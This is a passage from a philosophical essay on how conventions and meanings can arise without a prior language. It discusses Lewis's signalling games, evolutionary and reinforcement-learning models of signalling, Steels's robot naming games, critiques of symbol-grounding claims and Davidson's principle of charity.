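3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
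4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is another possible regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one did.

He later relaxed this to allow a few exceptions. The fourth and fifth conditions answer Quine's worry about an idle label. Villagers would sleep whatever their neighbours did, and no alternative would serve them as well. But a driver who keeps right would keep left if everybody else did. Keeping right is still a convention even when police fine people for driving on the left, because if everyone else drove on the left, hardly anyone would drive into oncoming traffic to avoid a fine.

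Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Requiring common knowledge excludes cases in which people behave alike but misunderstand one another. For example, each driver in a town might keep right because the others do, while wrongly believing that the others do so from blind habit and would never change. Lewis thought people rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth level, and he required only that they have evidence from which they could infer the further levels.

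Even so, Lewis's definition is too strict, because it requires people to know that there is an alternative. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. By Lewis's definition their language isn't conventional, which seems wrong. Burge argued that arbitrariness depends on people's situation and not on their beliefs about it. Their language is conventional because they could, with similar effort, have learned another that served the same purposes. The awning's code is arbitrary in the same sense, because the letters could be swapped even though neither machine represents that possibility.

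### The smallest signalling game

Lewis's best-known example comes from a poem about the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church learns how British troops are approaching and hangs lanterns in the belfry to signal Paul Revere, who must raise the alarm. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, reduce this to a game in which the troops come by land or by sea, the sexton hangs one lantern or two, and Revere prepares a defence on land or at sea. Both men succeed if the defence matches the attack. Suppose land and sea are equally likely.

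A rule for the sexton sets how many lanterns he hangs in each case. He has two choices for land and two for sea, so there are four such rules. Revere also has four rules, which makes 16 pairs. The table lists each pair's chance of success.

| Sexton's rule | Revere: one → land, two → sea | Revere: one → sea, two → land | Revere: always land | Revere: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
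| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If both men use the lanterns to tell land from sea, they either always succeed or always fail, depending on whether their rules match. This accounts for four pairs, two of each kind. In the other 12, either the sexton hangs the same number of lanterns whatever happens or Revere ignores what he sees, so Revere always prepares the same defence, which is right half the time.

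In each of the two winning pairs, neither the sexton nor Revere has a reason to change his rule, and neither wants the other to change. If the sexton alone reverses his rule, the chance of success falls from 1 to 0, and if he starts hanging the same number of lanterns every time, it falls to ½. The same is true of Revere.

In four other pairs, the sexton always hangs the same number of lanterns and Revere always prepares the same defence. These are equilibria too, since Revere learns nothing from the lanterns and the sexton can't influence a man who ignores them. Two people could therefore remain without a working signal, although either could change his rule without doing worse. In each of the remaining ten pairs, at least one of them could do better by changing only his own rule.

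Nothing in the table favours one winning pair over the other, because exchanging "one" and "two" throughout turns each pair into the other and leaves the numbers unchanged. Any reason to prefer one pair must come from outside the table, such as from what the two men did last time. If they picked their rules at random, they would have one chance in eight of hitting on a winning pair. In Lewis's own version the troops may also stay at home, in which case the sexton hangs no lantern. Each man then has 27 rules, and only six of the 729 pairs always succeed, which is less than one in a hundred. Luck helps less in larger systems, so people's ability to build on a partial success matters more.

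### From signals to sentences

We can now say what a lantern means without assuming its meaning in advance. In the first winning pair, one lantern means that the troops are coming by land, because the sexton hangs it when they are, Revere responds by defending the land, and each expects this of the other. Defending the land is correct here because the troops are coming that way and both men want to stop them. That is true whatever the lanterns mean, so it contradicts the circularity objection's assumption that behaviour can be correct or incorrect only under an interpretation.

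The resulting meaning is coarse. As Lepore and Stone point out, one lantern could be a report that the troops are coming by land or an order to defend the land. The same was true of the letter that opened the awning. "There's a bug on your back!" and "Swat the bug!" would also have the same meaning, because people say both when there is a bug and want the same response to each. Lewis thought this problem would mostly disappear in a full language, where a word such as "swat" has to contribute the same thing to many other sentences.

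Ordinary speech differs from lantern signals in another way. If Ann says that it is raining, Ben might take an umbrella, shut a window or do nothing, so no single action goes with the sentence. Usually, though, he believes her. But people don't choose their beliefs to suit their preferences, so Lewis changed his definition of convention in a 1975 paper, *Languages and Language*. He replaced the condition that people prefer to conform if others do with the condition that expecting others to conform gives each person a good reason to conform. The reason may be practical, as when Ann chooses her words, or it may be evidence, as when Ben believes what he hears.

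Lewis defined a language as a function that assigns to each sentence the possible circumstances in which it is true. There are infinitely many such languages. In one, "Snow is white" is true if snow is white, and in another it is true if grass is purple. A community uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speakers are truthful in a language if they say only what they believe to be true by its rules, and trusting if they believe that what others say is true by those rules. Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, notes that Lewis's 1969 theory required only truthfulness, and wonders whether he had good reason to add trust. One reason may be that truthfulness covers only the sender's side. A community in which nobody believed what others said would resemble the pairs in which Revere ignores the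 lanterns.

Critics point out that a liar wants others to be trusting but doesn't want to be truthful in return. People want to deceive far more often than drivers want to collide. Very long sentences are also a problem. If somebody recited a sentence of ten thousand words, listeners would suspect a bet rather than an attempt to tell them something, yet the sentence would still have a meaning. That meaning seems to come from the meanings of its words and the way they combine, so conventions probably have to govern words as well as whole sentences. These objections show that Lewis's account of language needs repair, but not that it is circular.

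### New words and mistaken words

Donald Davidson doubted that understanding depends on convention. If Ben says his sister is learning to dance the flamingo, his friends know he means the flamenco, although no convention gives "flamingo" that meaning. People also understand words that someone has just made up. Davidson concluded that shared conventions are a "practical crutch" that we need in practice but could in theory have done without.

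Gasparri (2020), in *Lexical Innovation and the Periphery of Language*, describes two immediate replies for those who think conventions give words their meanings. They can deny that a newly coined word has a meaning of the ordinary kind, or they can accept that conventions can change quickly. Armstrong (2015) gives the second reply in *Coordination, Triangulation, and Language Use*. Suppose a stranger walking a dog says that Mupsy loves to lick people, and you realise at once that Mupsy is the dog and not its owner. On Armstrong's view, a single use can be enough to start a convention, and you and the stranger now have one. A group has a convention as soon as it has solved a coordination problem in an arbitrary way and its members are committed to reusing that solution and expect one another to do so.

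Malcomson (2025), in *New Solutions, Old Problems*, asks what a speaker commits herself to by calling a dog "Mupsy". She can still say "that dog", or even invent a new name each time out of spite, and she can use the name again if she meets another Mupsy. People also change what they mean to suit their listeners. A father may count a cream-filled biscuit as a sandwich when talking to his child but not when ordering lunch. Armstrong could say that people are committed to keeping a word's meaning unless they have a reason to change it. Malcomson finds this plausible but too weak, because any speaker might have such a reason now. He thinks that what a speaker means depends on her intentions and that conventions only help us guess them.

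Conventions still matter. A convention of keeping right still holds when a driver swerves left to avoid a fallen tree, and Ben's friends understood "flamingo" partly because his other words had their usual meanings. *Change Don’t Come Easy* also rejects the idea that speakers renegotiate meanings as they go along. But Malcomson is right that a convention with exceptions can't by itself determine what somebody meant on a particular occasion.

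New words matter even more for the agreement problem. You understood "Mupsy" before there was any convention about it, and Armstrong accepts that the new convention can't explain how you did. Malcomson concludes that meaning comes before convention and that Armstrong therefore hasn't solved the agreement problem. The example also suggests a possible solution. If people can understand a sound that has no conventional meaning, one of Russell's elders could have pointed at a wolf and howled. If the others ran, they would have had a precedent. Their task would have been harder than yours, because you had the rest of an English sentence to help you.

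### Whether the agents already need a language

Malcomson argues that the agreement problem also defeats Lewis's theory. He notes that the sexton and Revere agreed on their signals beforehand, in words. Most of Lewis's other examples have a similar origin. Representatives of several countries agreed on the International Code of Signals, and officials decide what railway and road signs mean. When hikers follow marks on trees, they already know that the marks are signals. In his account of natural language, Lewis starts with a range of languages whose sentences already have meanings and asks which of them a community uses.

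This is the weaker part of the criticism. Lewis used the lanterns to show what a signalling convention is, and a convention that begins in words can continue without them. He described four campers who agree to look for firewood in different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never heard of it has replaced one of them, but each still goes in his usual direction because he expects the others to go in theirs. Similarly, we can describe many possible languages today without supposing that the first speakers could. But it is fair to complain that Lewis doesn't explain how anyone first comes to treat a mark as a signal.

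Malcomson's more serious argument is that even in the simplest cases, the agents have beliefs about each other's beliefs and intentions. They also think of what they are doing in a particular way, as meeting someone or keeping to a lane. He concludes that they must have concepts and that "language is already on the scene". Removing the beliefs wouldn't help. Suppose two rowers keep in time and, without noticing, also keep to the beat of "God Save the King". They have a convention of rowing in time but not of rowing to that tune, and Malcomson thinks this is because of how they understand what they are doing. Creatures without beliefs would have no understanding of their behaviour, so nothing would determine which of its many regularities was the convention.

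The two regularities can also be distinguished by their effects on the boat. If the rowers speed up together, they lose the tune but the boat still moves smoothly, whereas if one of them falls out of time with the others, the boat slows down. They keep in time with each other because this moves the boat smoothly, and matching the tune doesn't contribute to that. Millikan distinguished the hoverfly's real rule from invented rivals in the same way. So something other than the rowers' understanding may be able to pick out their convention.

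### Language explained by thought

Lewis could also accept that his agents have beliefs but deny that they must therefore have a language. He explains what words mean by what speakers believe, want and expect. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, writes out the 1975 theory for a single sentence, and all the conditions are about people's states of mind. Roughly, a sentence means that it is raining if people who say it ordinarily believe that it is raining, people who hear it ordinarily come to believe this, and everyone believes that this pattern holds and has a reason to continue it.

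If those states of mind need words, Lewis has explained language by language after all. Davidson thought they do, and said language "is a condition for having conventions". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no argument for putting thought and language on an equal footing has won wide acceptance, and theories built on this idea are much less precise than Lewis's. Simons (2016), in *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record*, argues from studies of how children acquire language that intentions to communicate are more basic than conventions.

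A better objection is that *some* thoughts depend on a shared language. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he held that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the difference. Henry Jackman argues that Lewis needs people whose thoughts have content independently of their shared language, and that such examples suggest we are not like that. This isn't a problem for an account of how language began. The first speakers could have had thoughts about wolves without help from experts, and later thoughts could depend on the language that grew out of those earlier thoughts. But Lewis also wanted to explain what gives "elm" its meaning now. If Putnam's belief about elms depends on what "elm" means in English, that belief can't be part of the explanation.

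In *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, Speaks (2003) goes further and argues that beliefs depend partly on the meanings of public words, along with what people perceive and are disposed to do. He recognises that this threatens to be circular, because he then has to explain what public words mean without relying on those beliefs.

So Lewis breaks the circle that worried Russell and Quine, in which words get their meaning from an agreement made in words. His agents can begin with a lucky match and continue by precedent, without saying anything. He doesn't explain how Revere's expectation that the troops will come by land is about troops. If we explained that by a convention among Revere's inner symbols, and the convention required beliefs, we would be using thought to explain thought. In the terms Harnad uses for symbol grounding, Lewis has explained how derived meaning can arise without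 an agreement, but he hasn't explained intrinsic meaning. Horst's claim that conventions require a shared understanding is true of conventions as Lewis defined them.

### Convention without beliefs

In *Social Ontology as Convention*, Bickhard (2008) tries to remove the beliefs from the account of convention. He objects that under a theory like Lewis's, two people count as taking a walk together only if each believes that they are, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Nobody has all these beliefs, and toddlers and pets, with whom we clearly have social relationships, have very few of them. Lewis can partly answer this objection because he required only evidence that would support the higher-level beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. But his theory still needs agents who can reason about one another, and he said that a child who conforms without a reason is not a party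 to the convention.

Bickhard also thinks most theories of belief are circular. They treat a mental state as a code for something in the world. But like the pin that stood for Paris, a code such as Morse works only for someone who can already think about what it stands for.

Bickhard starts with what an animal is ready to do. A frog that sees a small dark speck is ready to flick out its tongue and eat. If the speck is a thrown pebble, the frog flicks its tongue and gets no food. Its anticipation was wrong, and the frog can register this without comparing its state with the world from outside. He thinks the frog's state represents the possibility of flicking its tongue and eating, not necessarily a fly. This avoids some of the dispute about exactly what the frog's state means.

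When two such creatures meet, what each can do depends on what the other is ready to do. This is a coordination problem, and they solve it if their anticipations fit together. Bickhard calls the solution a "situation convention". It may occur only once or become established, as when two people meet by chance for lunch one Tuesday, enjoy it, and return on later Tuesdays until each counts on the other to be there. Nobody has to hold a series of beliefs about beliefs, because it is enough that their anticipations fit. In Bickhard's view, speaking changes such shared situations rather than sending coded thoughts from one head to another.

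This is a promising way to avoid explaining thought in terms of thought, but it isn't complete. We need a reason to say that the frog made a *mistake* and didn't merely flick its tongue and go without food. Bickhard says the standard for a mistake comes from biological function, which he discusses elsewhere, so he needs something like Millikan's account and faces some of the same difficulties. His two diners also "wonder" whether the other will come, which sounds like having beliefs. He still has to show that a frog's simple anticipations can develop into something that complicated.

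The mathematics of the signalling game doesn't require beliefs, since the table for Revere and the sexton contains only rules and rates of success. Lepore and Stone give the example of honeybees, which dance to show one another where nectar is. There is some evidence that different species have different dances, so the code is at least partly arbitrary. Bees don't need expectations about each other to coordinate, because natural selection favours those whose dances and responses match. Lewis wouldn't have called the dance a convention, and Malcomson accepts the word for such behaviour only in the loosest sense. Millikan uses it more broadly, for any pattern that people copy mainly because of precedent, whether or not they reason about it. The bees' dance still wouldn't qualify, because it is inherited.

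Such a code needs something that makes matching rules last and mismatched ones disappear. For people, this can be a wish to be understood. For bees, it is natural selection, because bees that misread the dance go hungry. Simple learning without beliefs might also be enough. An awning has no stake in whether it is wired correctly, since a mistake affects only the shopkeeper.

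## Simulations and robots: conventions among agents that start with no meanings

The philosopher Brian Skyrms removed the beliefs and the reasoning from Lewis's signalling game. Lewis's sexton and Revere keep to their rules because each expects the other to. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Skyrms replaced these expectations with natural selection. A rule spreads if the individuals who follow it do well, whether or not they can think. (An interpretation is an assignment of meanings here.)

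Suppose 60% of the animals in a population inherit a code in which a single call goes with hawks and a double call goes with snakes, and the other 40% inherit the reverse. They meet in random pairs, and a pair succeeds only if both animals have the same code. Animals with the first code succeed in 60% of their meetings, and those with the second in 40%. If animals leave offspring in proportion to their successes, the first code's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over the next three generations. The second code would have spread instead if it had started with the larger share.

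In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith list four processes that can keep a code in use. From the least thinking required to the most, they are evolution, trial and error, copying whoever succeeds, and the rational choice that Lewis assumed.

### Learning a code from urns

Suppose the engineer installs the two awning machines without giving them a code. Machine 1 has one urn for rain and one for sun, each containing a ball marked A and a ball marked B. It draws a ball from the urn for the current weather and sends that letter. Machine 2 has one urn for each letter, each containing a ball marked "open" and a ball marked "fold". It draws from the urn for the letter it receives and moves the awning accordingly. Each machine then returns its ball to the urn it came from and, if the awning's position suits the weather, adds another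 ball of the same kind.

| Round | Weather | Letter | Awning | Rain urn | Sun urn | A urn | B urn | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 1 open, 1 fold | 1 open, 1 fold | 50% |
| 1 | rain | A | opens | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 2 open, 1 fold | 1 open, 1 fold | 51% |
| 2 | sun | A | opens (wrong) | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 2 open, 1 fold | 1 open, 1 fold | 51% |
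| 3 | sun | B | folds | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 2 B | 2 open, 1 fold | 1 open, 2 fold | 56% |
| 4 | rain | A | opens | 3 A, 1 B | 1 A, 2 B | 3 open, 1 fold | 1 open, 2 fold | 59% |

The first success raises the machines' average chance of success only slightly, to 51%. In rain, they can now succeed through A, with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or through B, with probability 1/3 × 1/2, for a total of 61%. But in sun their chance falls to 42%, because Machine 2 has become more likely to open the awning when it receives A. The third round corrects this by linking B with folding. If the first success had come from sending B in rain, the odds would have shifted towards the opposite code.

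By the end of the fourth round, Machine 1 sends A three-quarters of the time in rain and a third of the time in sun. If rain and sun are equally likely, receiving an A raises the probability of rain from 50% to 69%. Skyrms measures the information this gives about rain by dividing the new probability by the old one and taking the logarithm to base 2, as Freeborn (2025) explains in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*. A carried no information about rain at the start, carries 0.47 bits after four rounds, and would carry one bit in a perfect code.

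Each machine's habits depend only on what the other did in earlier rounds. As with Revere's lanterns, what counts as a success doesn't depend on what the signals mean.

### Where the learning ends up

Four lucky rounds don't show that the machines will establish a code rather than drift into a state where Machine 1 sends letters without regard to the weather and Machine 2 ignores them. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that a code does emerge when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. With probability 1, the proportion of successes tends to 100%. If each urn starts with one ball of each kind, the two possible codes are equally likely.

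The table illustrates the main idea of the proof. We multiply the number of A balls in Machine 1's rain urn by the number of B balls in its sun urn, then subtract the product of the other two numbers in its urns. The result is zero when Machine 1 is equally likely to send A in either weather. In the table it goes from 0 to 1, stays there after the failure, and rises to 3 and then 5. The proof uses each kind of ball's share of the total instead of these raw numbers. Argiento and colleagues showed that when the difference is not zero, learning tends to move it further from zero. A state in which the letters carry no information is therefore unstable.

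The theorem is about the long run and doesn't give the number of rounds the machines will need, nor does it extend to larger codes. In *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, Barrett and Zollman (2008) report simulations with 1,000 runs of a million rounds each, counting a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80% at the end. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states and three signals, 21.9% with four of each, and 59.4% with eight of each.

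More time alone would not have fixed the failing runs. Suppose the awning also has a third position for snow, and the machines can use a third letter, C. Machine 1 sends A in both rain and sun, and either B or C in snow. Machine 2 takes the snow position on B or C, but on A it opens or folds at random. The awning is always right in snow and right half the time otherwise, so the success rate is two-thirds, and neither machine can raise it by changing alone. For example, if only Machine 1 switched to a separate letter for each kind of weather, sending B in sun, Machine 2 would take the snow position on every sunny day, and the rate would fall to a half.

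Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that learning can settle permanently on such outcomes. For any number of equally likely states and any number of signals, the expected success rate rises on average and settles, but not always at the maximum. Learning can end with several signals for one state, or one signal for several states, as long as a state with several signals shares none of them with another state. States and signals then fall into separate groups, and the success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. In the snow example, rain and sun form one group with A, and snow forms another with B and C, so the success rate is two-thirds. Hu and colleagues remark that most ordinary languages have such flaws too.

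Unequal probabilities cause a different problem. If it rains on nine days in ten, a machine that always opens the awning is right 90% of the time. Both letters can then become linked with rain, and since failure carries no penalty, nothing undoes those links.

Forgetting helps learners develop a reliable code. When Barrett and Zollman gave eight-state learners two extra balls after a success and took one away after a failure, the share of runs that came close to perfect signalling rose from 41% to 89%. A learner that never loses a ball keeps acting on early successes that came from a poor code.

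These models also assume that sender and receiver want the same acts. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search of hundreds of thousands of three-state games in which the two agents' preferences could differ. The more their preferences agreed, the more likely a game was to support informative signals. A few games supported such signals even though the agents ranked the acts in opposite orders in every state.

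### Changing a code that is already in use

Once a sender and a receiver share a code, a change by only one of them makes communication worse. Honeybees seem to have changed codes despite this. Some species dance on horizontal combs and point directly at the food. Others dance on vertical combs, where direct pointing is impossible, and use "straight up" to mean the direction of the sun. A dancer that adopted the second code among bees that followed the first would send them the wrong way.

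In *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, Chrupała (2026) simulated bee colonies with heritable traits, such as how sharply workers point and how readily other workers follow them. Direct pointing evolved easily when food was moderately hard to find by random search. It failed to evolve when food was so scarce that bees rarely had anything to signal, or so plentiful that they found it without help.

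Chrupała then gave vertical combs a separate advantage and let colonies vary in how much weight dancers and followers each put on gravity. If the advantage and the mutations were large enough, colonies reliably switched to the gravity code without a breakdown in communication. With small mutations, the switch was also more likely if changes in dancers and followers tended to occur together. In less favourable conditions, the switch was rare but possible.

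The real history is uncertain. According to Chrupała, Schlenker and colleagues argued in 2026 that the common ancestor of these bees probably already danced on vertical combs. But the simulation is relevant even if bees evolved differently. Pointing at food is not arbitrary, because the dance matches the direction of the flight. The gravity code is more abstract, and the simulated colonies kept communicating as they moved from pointing to the gravity code.

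### Naming games and Steels's robots

In a naming game, the agents invent their own words, whereas the urn machines start with a fixed set of letters. In a simple version, a speaker and a hearer look at the same object, and the speaker names it, making up a word if she doesn't have one. If the hearer doesn't know the word, he learns it. If he does, both drop any other words they had for that object. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) credits Luc Steels with developing such games in the 1990s, and later researchers with showing that whole populations can reach a shared vocabulary without central control. In its own experiment, people supply the labels instead, and the agents must learn to apply them to what they perceive.

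Steels (2008) argued in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* that it matters who supplies the labels. His example was Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s that could follow an instruction to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid. Shakey's programmers had worked out in advance how it should apply "big" and "pyramid", so Steels agreed with critics that the meanings came from the programmers. He thought the same was true of robots that learn words from examples, because people choose the examples and the words. He wanted robots to develop both words and categories on their own.

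His robots played a guessing game about colours. In one version, two humanoid robots with cameras for eyes walk up to a table of colour samples. The speaker picks a sample, finds a category that fits only that sample, and says the word for that category. The hearer looks up the category it associates with the word and points to the sample that fits. The game succeeds if that is the sample the speaker picked.

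The agents start with no words and no colour categories. A category is a region of colours around a typical example, and an agent adds a new one when it can't tell the chosen sample from the others. A speaker without a word for a category makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima". After a success, both agents strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used. They also score the categories themselves.

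Words and categories therefore affect each other. Suppose the speaker uses "wabado" for greenish blues and the hearer uses it for all blues. They will succeed when only one sample is blue, but they may fail when two are. They adjust after such failures, and over many games their categories become similar, though never identical. Agents that practised telling colours apart without talking succeeded at that task, but their categories varied much more.

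As when we sorted numbers into groups, something comes from outside the circle, here the colour samples. If the experimenters show only shades of blue, the robots develop fine distinctions among blues.

Steels reports that 20 agents in an experiment reached "almost total success", whereas without coordination they could have succeeded only by chance. He concluded that the symbol grounding problem was solved, because nobody had programmed in the agents' words or categories or supplied them through chosen examples. He also rejected Searle's view that a system's states can be about things only if it is made of the right biological material. Steels thinks what matters is how the system is organised, as with money. European economies carried on when the euro replaced the franc and the lira overnight.

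### Success without a shared code

Steels offered the agents' growing success as an objective test of his claim. But agents can succeed even if they use their signals in different ways.

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, placed simulated agents in separate environments. The sender sees red or green and sends a signal, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. The agents take turns in these roles. Both learn whether they earned a reward, but neither finds out what the other saw or did. In 1,000 runs with two agents, the pairs learned to earn the maximum reward, but in about 40% of runs the two agents used the signals in opposite ways.

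Suppose the right response is to open the switch on red and close it on green. Ann sends X for red, and Ben opens the switch on X. When they change roles, Ben sends Y for red, and Ann opens the switch on Y. Both exchanges produce the right response, but if Ann received the X that she sends for red, she would close the switch. And if she assumed that Ben reads X as she does, she would wrongly conclude that closing the switch is the right response to red.

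This can happen because a pair plays two separate games, Ann to Ben and Ben to Ann, and nothing makes the two codes match. Adding a third agent, Carl, links the games. Ben reads a signal the same way whoever sends it, so Ann and Carl must use the same signals for the same things if he is to understand them both. The same argument applies to every other pair of senders, and each agent must read signals as the other two send them, so all three must share one code. In the simulations with three agents who all interacted, the receiver did what the sender would have done in 98% of cases by the end of training.

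When Kondylidis and colleagues kept two of three agents from interacting with each other, the agents earned almost the maximum reward. The figure fell to 50% when the researchers lifted the restriction, and after another 10,000 games the average was still only 71%. Pairs that had shared a code adapted when a newcomer joined, but pairs with opposite codes often didn't.

"Misunderstanding" may be too strong a word. We could say that X means red when Ann sends it and green when Ben does, just as "my coat" refers to different coats depending on who is speaking. But Ann and Ben lack a consistent convention, one assignment of meanings that they follow both when sending and when receiving, and their success doesn't show that they have one. Steels's robots are less open to this criticism because they look at the same table, they point, and many agents take part.

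A second gap between success and understanding appears when signals have parts. In an example from Freeborn, a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender reports the type of clothing, another reports the colour, and the receiver has to name the outfit. Standard learners can do this perfectly, but they learn a response to each pair of messages, as if the pair were a single word. If only the message for "red" arrives, they can't use it to rule out the blue outfits.

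Freeborn agrees with earlier critics that such a receiver doesn't treat the parts as meaningful, even though we can read them that way. He describes two other receivers that can use one part when the other is missing. One learns from each message separately, and the other learns from the messages both separately and in combination. This matters for symbol grounding because Harnad's definition of a symbol system requires symbols that combine.

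### Who decides what counts as success

Taddeo and Floridi call their ban on borrowed meaning the "zero semantical commitment condition". They applied it to eight proposals published before Steels made his claim, including one by Paul Vogt, who worked on related robot experiments. They found that all eight assumed some of the meaning they were supposed to explain. They didn't think this made the proposals useless, since a robot can work well without solving the philosophical problem.

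Urn learning seems to meet this condition, since the balls mean nothing at the start and nobody tells Machine 2 what A stands for, but somebody has to decide when the machines add a ball. Müller points out that Taddeo and Floridi reject systems whose standard of success is built in or comes from a teacher. He agrees that such standards break the condition, but he thinks this makes the condition impossible to satisfy. Taddeo and Floridi's own two-machine robot has no goals, so it can't *try* to do anything, and no way of assigning its symbols is better than another. Without goals, Müller says, the robot is no different from a sunflower turning towards the light, but giving it a goal would break the condition.

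Müller may concede too much. He also says that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no meanings. If he is right, a goal isn't a meaning, and a designer who supplies a goal hasn't necessarily supplied a meaning. The designer sets the machines' goal through the rule for adding balls, which specifies that an open awning suits rain. The rule doesn't mention A or B, and the machines develop that code themselves.

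His question of whose success this is remains unanswered. The programmer decides which outcomes add a ball, and a machine that never adds one is no worse off. Müller grants that Steels's robots partly model how language works, but he adds that "a model of lactation does not produce milk". The objection also applies to the bee simulation, which replaces the reward with natural selection, because a simulated colony that misreads its dances doesn't starve as a real one does. It only leaves fewer copies of itself in a computer's memory.

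One reply is that agents can develop shared words without being told whether an exchange succeeded. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) describes one such naming game, in which two agents attend to the same object and the speaker proposes a word. The listener compares how well that word and its own current word fit its internal representation of the object. If the speaker's word fits at least as well, the listener accepts it. If the representation is half as probable given the speaker's word as given the listener's word, the listener accepts the speaker's word with a probability of one half.

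This weakens Müller's objection but doesn't remove it. The designer no longer defines communicative success, but still writes the acceptance rule and makes both agents attend to the same object. We can still ask why it matters to the listener whether a word fits.

The simulations answer one part of the circularity objection by showing how two rules that depend on each other can develop when neither side starts with a code. But a simulation can't show whether the resulting signals mean anything to the agents, because the programmer would record the same ball counts and success rates either way.

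Müller therefore distinguishes an easy problem of symbol grounding from a hard one, following Chalmers's distinction between the easy and hard problems of consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do, and Steels's robots contribute to solving it. The hard problem is to explain how anything physical gives rise to meaning at all. Müller thinks the hard problem involves conscious experience, because the experience of understanding is a basic part of what we call understanding. Someone who denies that meaning requires experience has less reason to think a hard problem would remain after the easy one was solved.

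### What the signals represent

Planer and Godfrey-Smith doubt that there is always a single right answer to what a signal means. They distinguish looking back at what the signal gives information about from looking forward to the conditions in which the receiver's response succeeds. Both give the same answer when one lantern means a land attack, but they differ if the frog's eye sends the same signal for flies and harmless specks. The signal then carries the information "fly or speck", but the response succeeds only if there is a fly.

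Planer and Godfrey-Smith think we can recognise both of these as meanings, though many philosophers have tried to decide which is the real one. Like Lewis, they hold that describing the sender's and receiver's rules, what those rules achieve and why they exist fully explains the signal's meaning. This would remove some of the indeterminacy problem, because A could carry information about a wet sensor and also have rain as the condition in which opening the awning succeeds. Their view wouldn't persuade Müller, because an account of what the rules achieve still depends on whose purposes they serve.

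They also report Lewis's suggestion for telling reports from orders. A signal is more like a report if the receiver has more freedom to decide what to do about it, and more like an order if the sender has more freedom to decide when to send it. Later philosophers have refined this idea. Neither machine in the awning pair has such freedom, so it isn't surprising that A could be either a report or an order.

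Harnad's problem is about symbols inside a single system, and the sender and receiver can be parts of one organism. A memory is a bit like a message from an earlier self to a later one. But Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that a receiver isn't just whatever comes next in a chain of causes. Neurons pass signals along, as the wire between the awning machines does, but they also combine signals and produce new patterns of activity, so it is often unclear which part of a brain is the sender and which is the receiver. Planer and Godfrey-Smith suspect that people see messages in such systems too readily because they are so used to words, diagrams and maps.

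## Natural language: how people come to share meanings

In conversation, it is easy to tell the sender from the receiver. When Ann tells Ben that there is a horse in the garden, she sends, he receives, and he usually understands. Yet what "horse" means and how people use it depend on each other, so the circularity objection seems to apply to English too. Since people do understand each other, defenders of symbol grounding infer that the same circle can't be a fault in a machine. But this follows only if whatever makes the circle harmless for people is also available to the machine, so we need to look at how people manage it. (Interpretation here means the act of working out what somebody's words mean.)

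### Working out beliefs and meanings together

Quine imagined a translator who must work out an unknown language using only its speakers' behaviour and surroundings. He concluded that no translation would be uniquely correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Donald Davidson developed the case into a theory of how people understand one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the theory covers speakers in a supermarket queue as well as those in remote places.

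Suppose we watch a stranger, Ida, on ten rainy mornings and ten dry ones. She says "zorp" on nine of the rainy mornings and one of the dry ones. Suppose also that she says it exactly when she believes it is true. If "zorp" means that it is raining, she was right about the weather on 18 of the 20 mornings. If it means that it is dry, she was right on only two. Both hypotheses fit everything she said, as long as we attribute to her the beliefs that each one requires.

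What Ida says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, so we can't work out either from her speech alone. If we knew one, we could work out the other. But we can't easily find out her beliefs first, because the best evidence for most of them is what she says.

Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. We assume that a speaker is mostly right about plain matters in front of her and that her beliefs mostly fit together. The first assumption favours translating "zorp" as "it is raining". The second helps with other words. If Ida often accepts "zorp" and "plim" on the same morning, we shouldn't translate "plim" as "it is dry".

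We can then go back to the two mornings that didn't fit. Perhaps a neighbour was hosing Ida's window on the dry morning, and her curtains were closed on the rainy one. So charity gives us a first translation without requiring us to think that she is always right. We can use this translation to find her mistakes, which can then help us improve it. We sorted numbers into groups in the same way, by starting with a guess and correcting it.

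Davidson thought that an interpreter has to be charitable. If somebody's beliefs about rain were nearly all false, he argued, we would have no reason to think they were about rain. Other philosophers think he asked for too much agreement. If Ida's teachers told her that whales are fish, we should expect her to believe it. Richard Grandy suggested that we credit people with the beliefs we would have had in their place, including the false ones. His suggestion replaces Davidson's second equation with a better one but keeps the same method.

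Charity also does not always leave a single interpretation. Davidson accepted that permutations like Putnam's would fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, and compared the rival interpretations to different scales for measuring temperature.

The principle of charity explains how one thinker can understand another. Its main limitation for symbol grounding is that it doesn't explain how anyone comes to have thoughts in the first place. The interpreter already has beliefs about the weather, can see that it is raining, and knows what it is to believe something.

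### Inventing signs for a game

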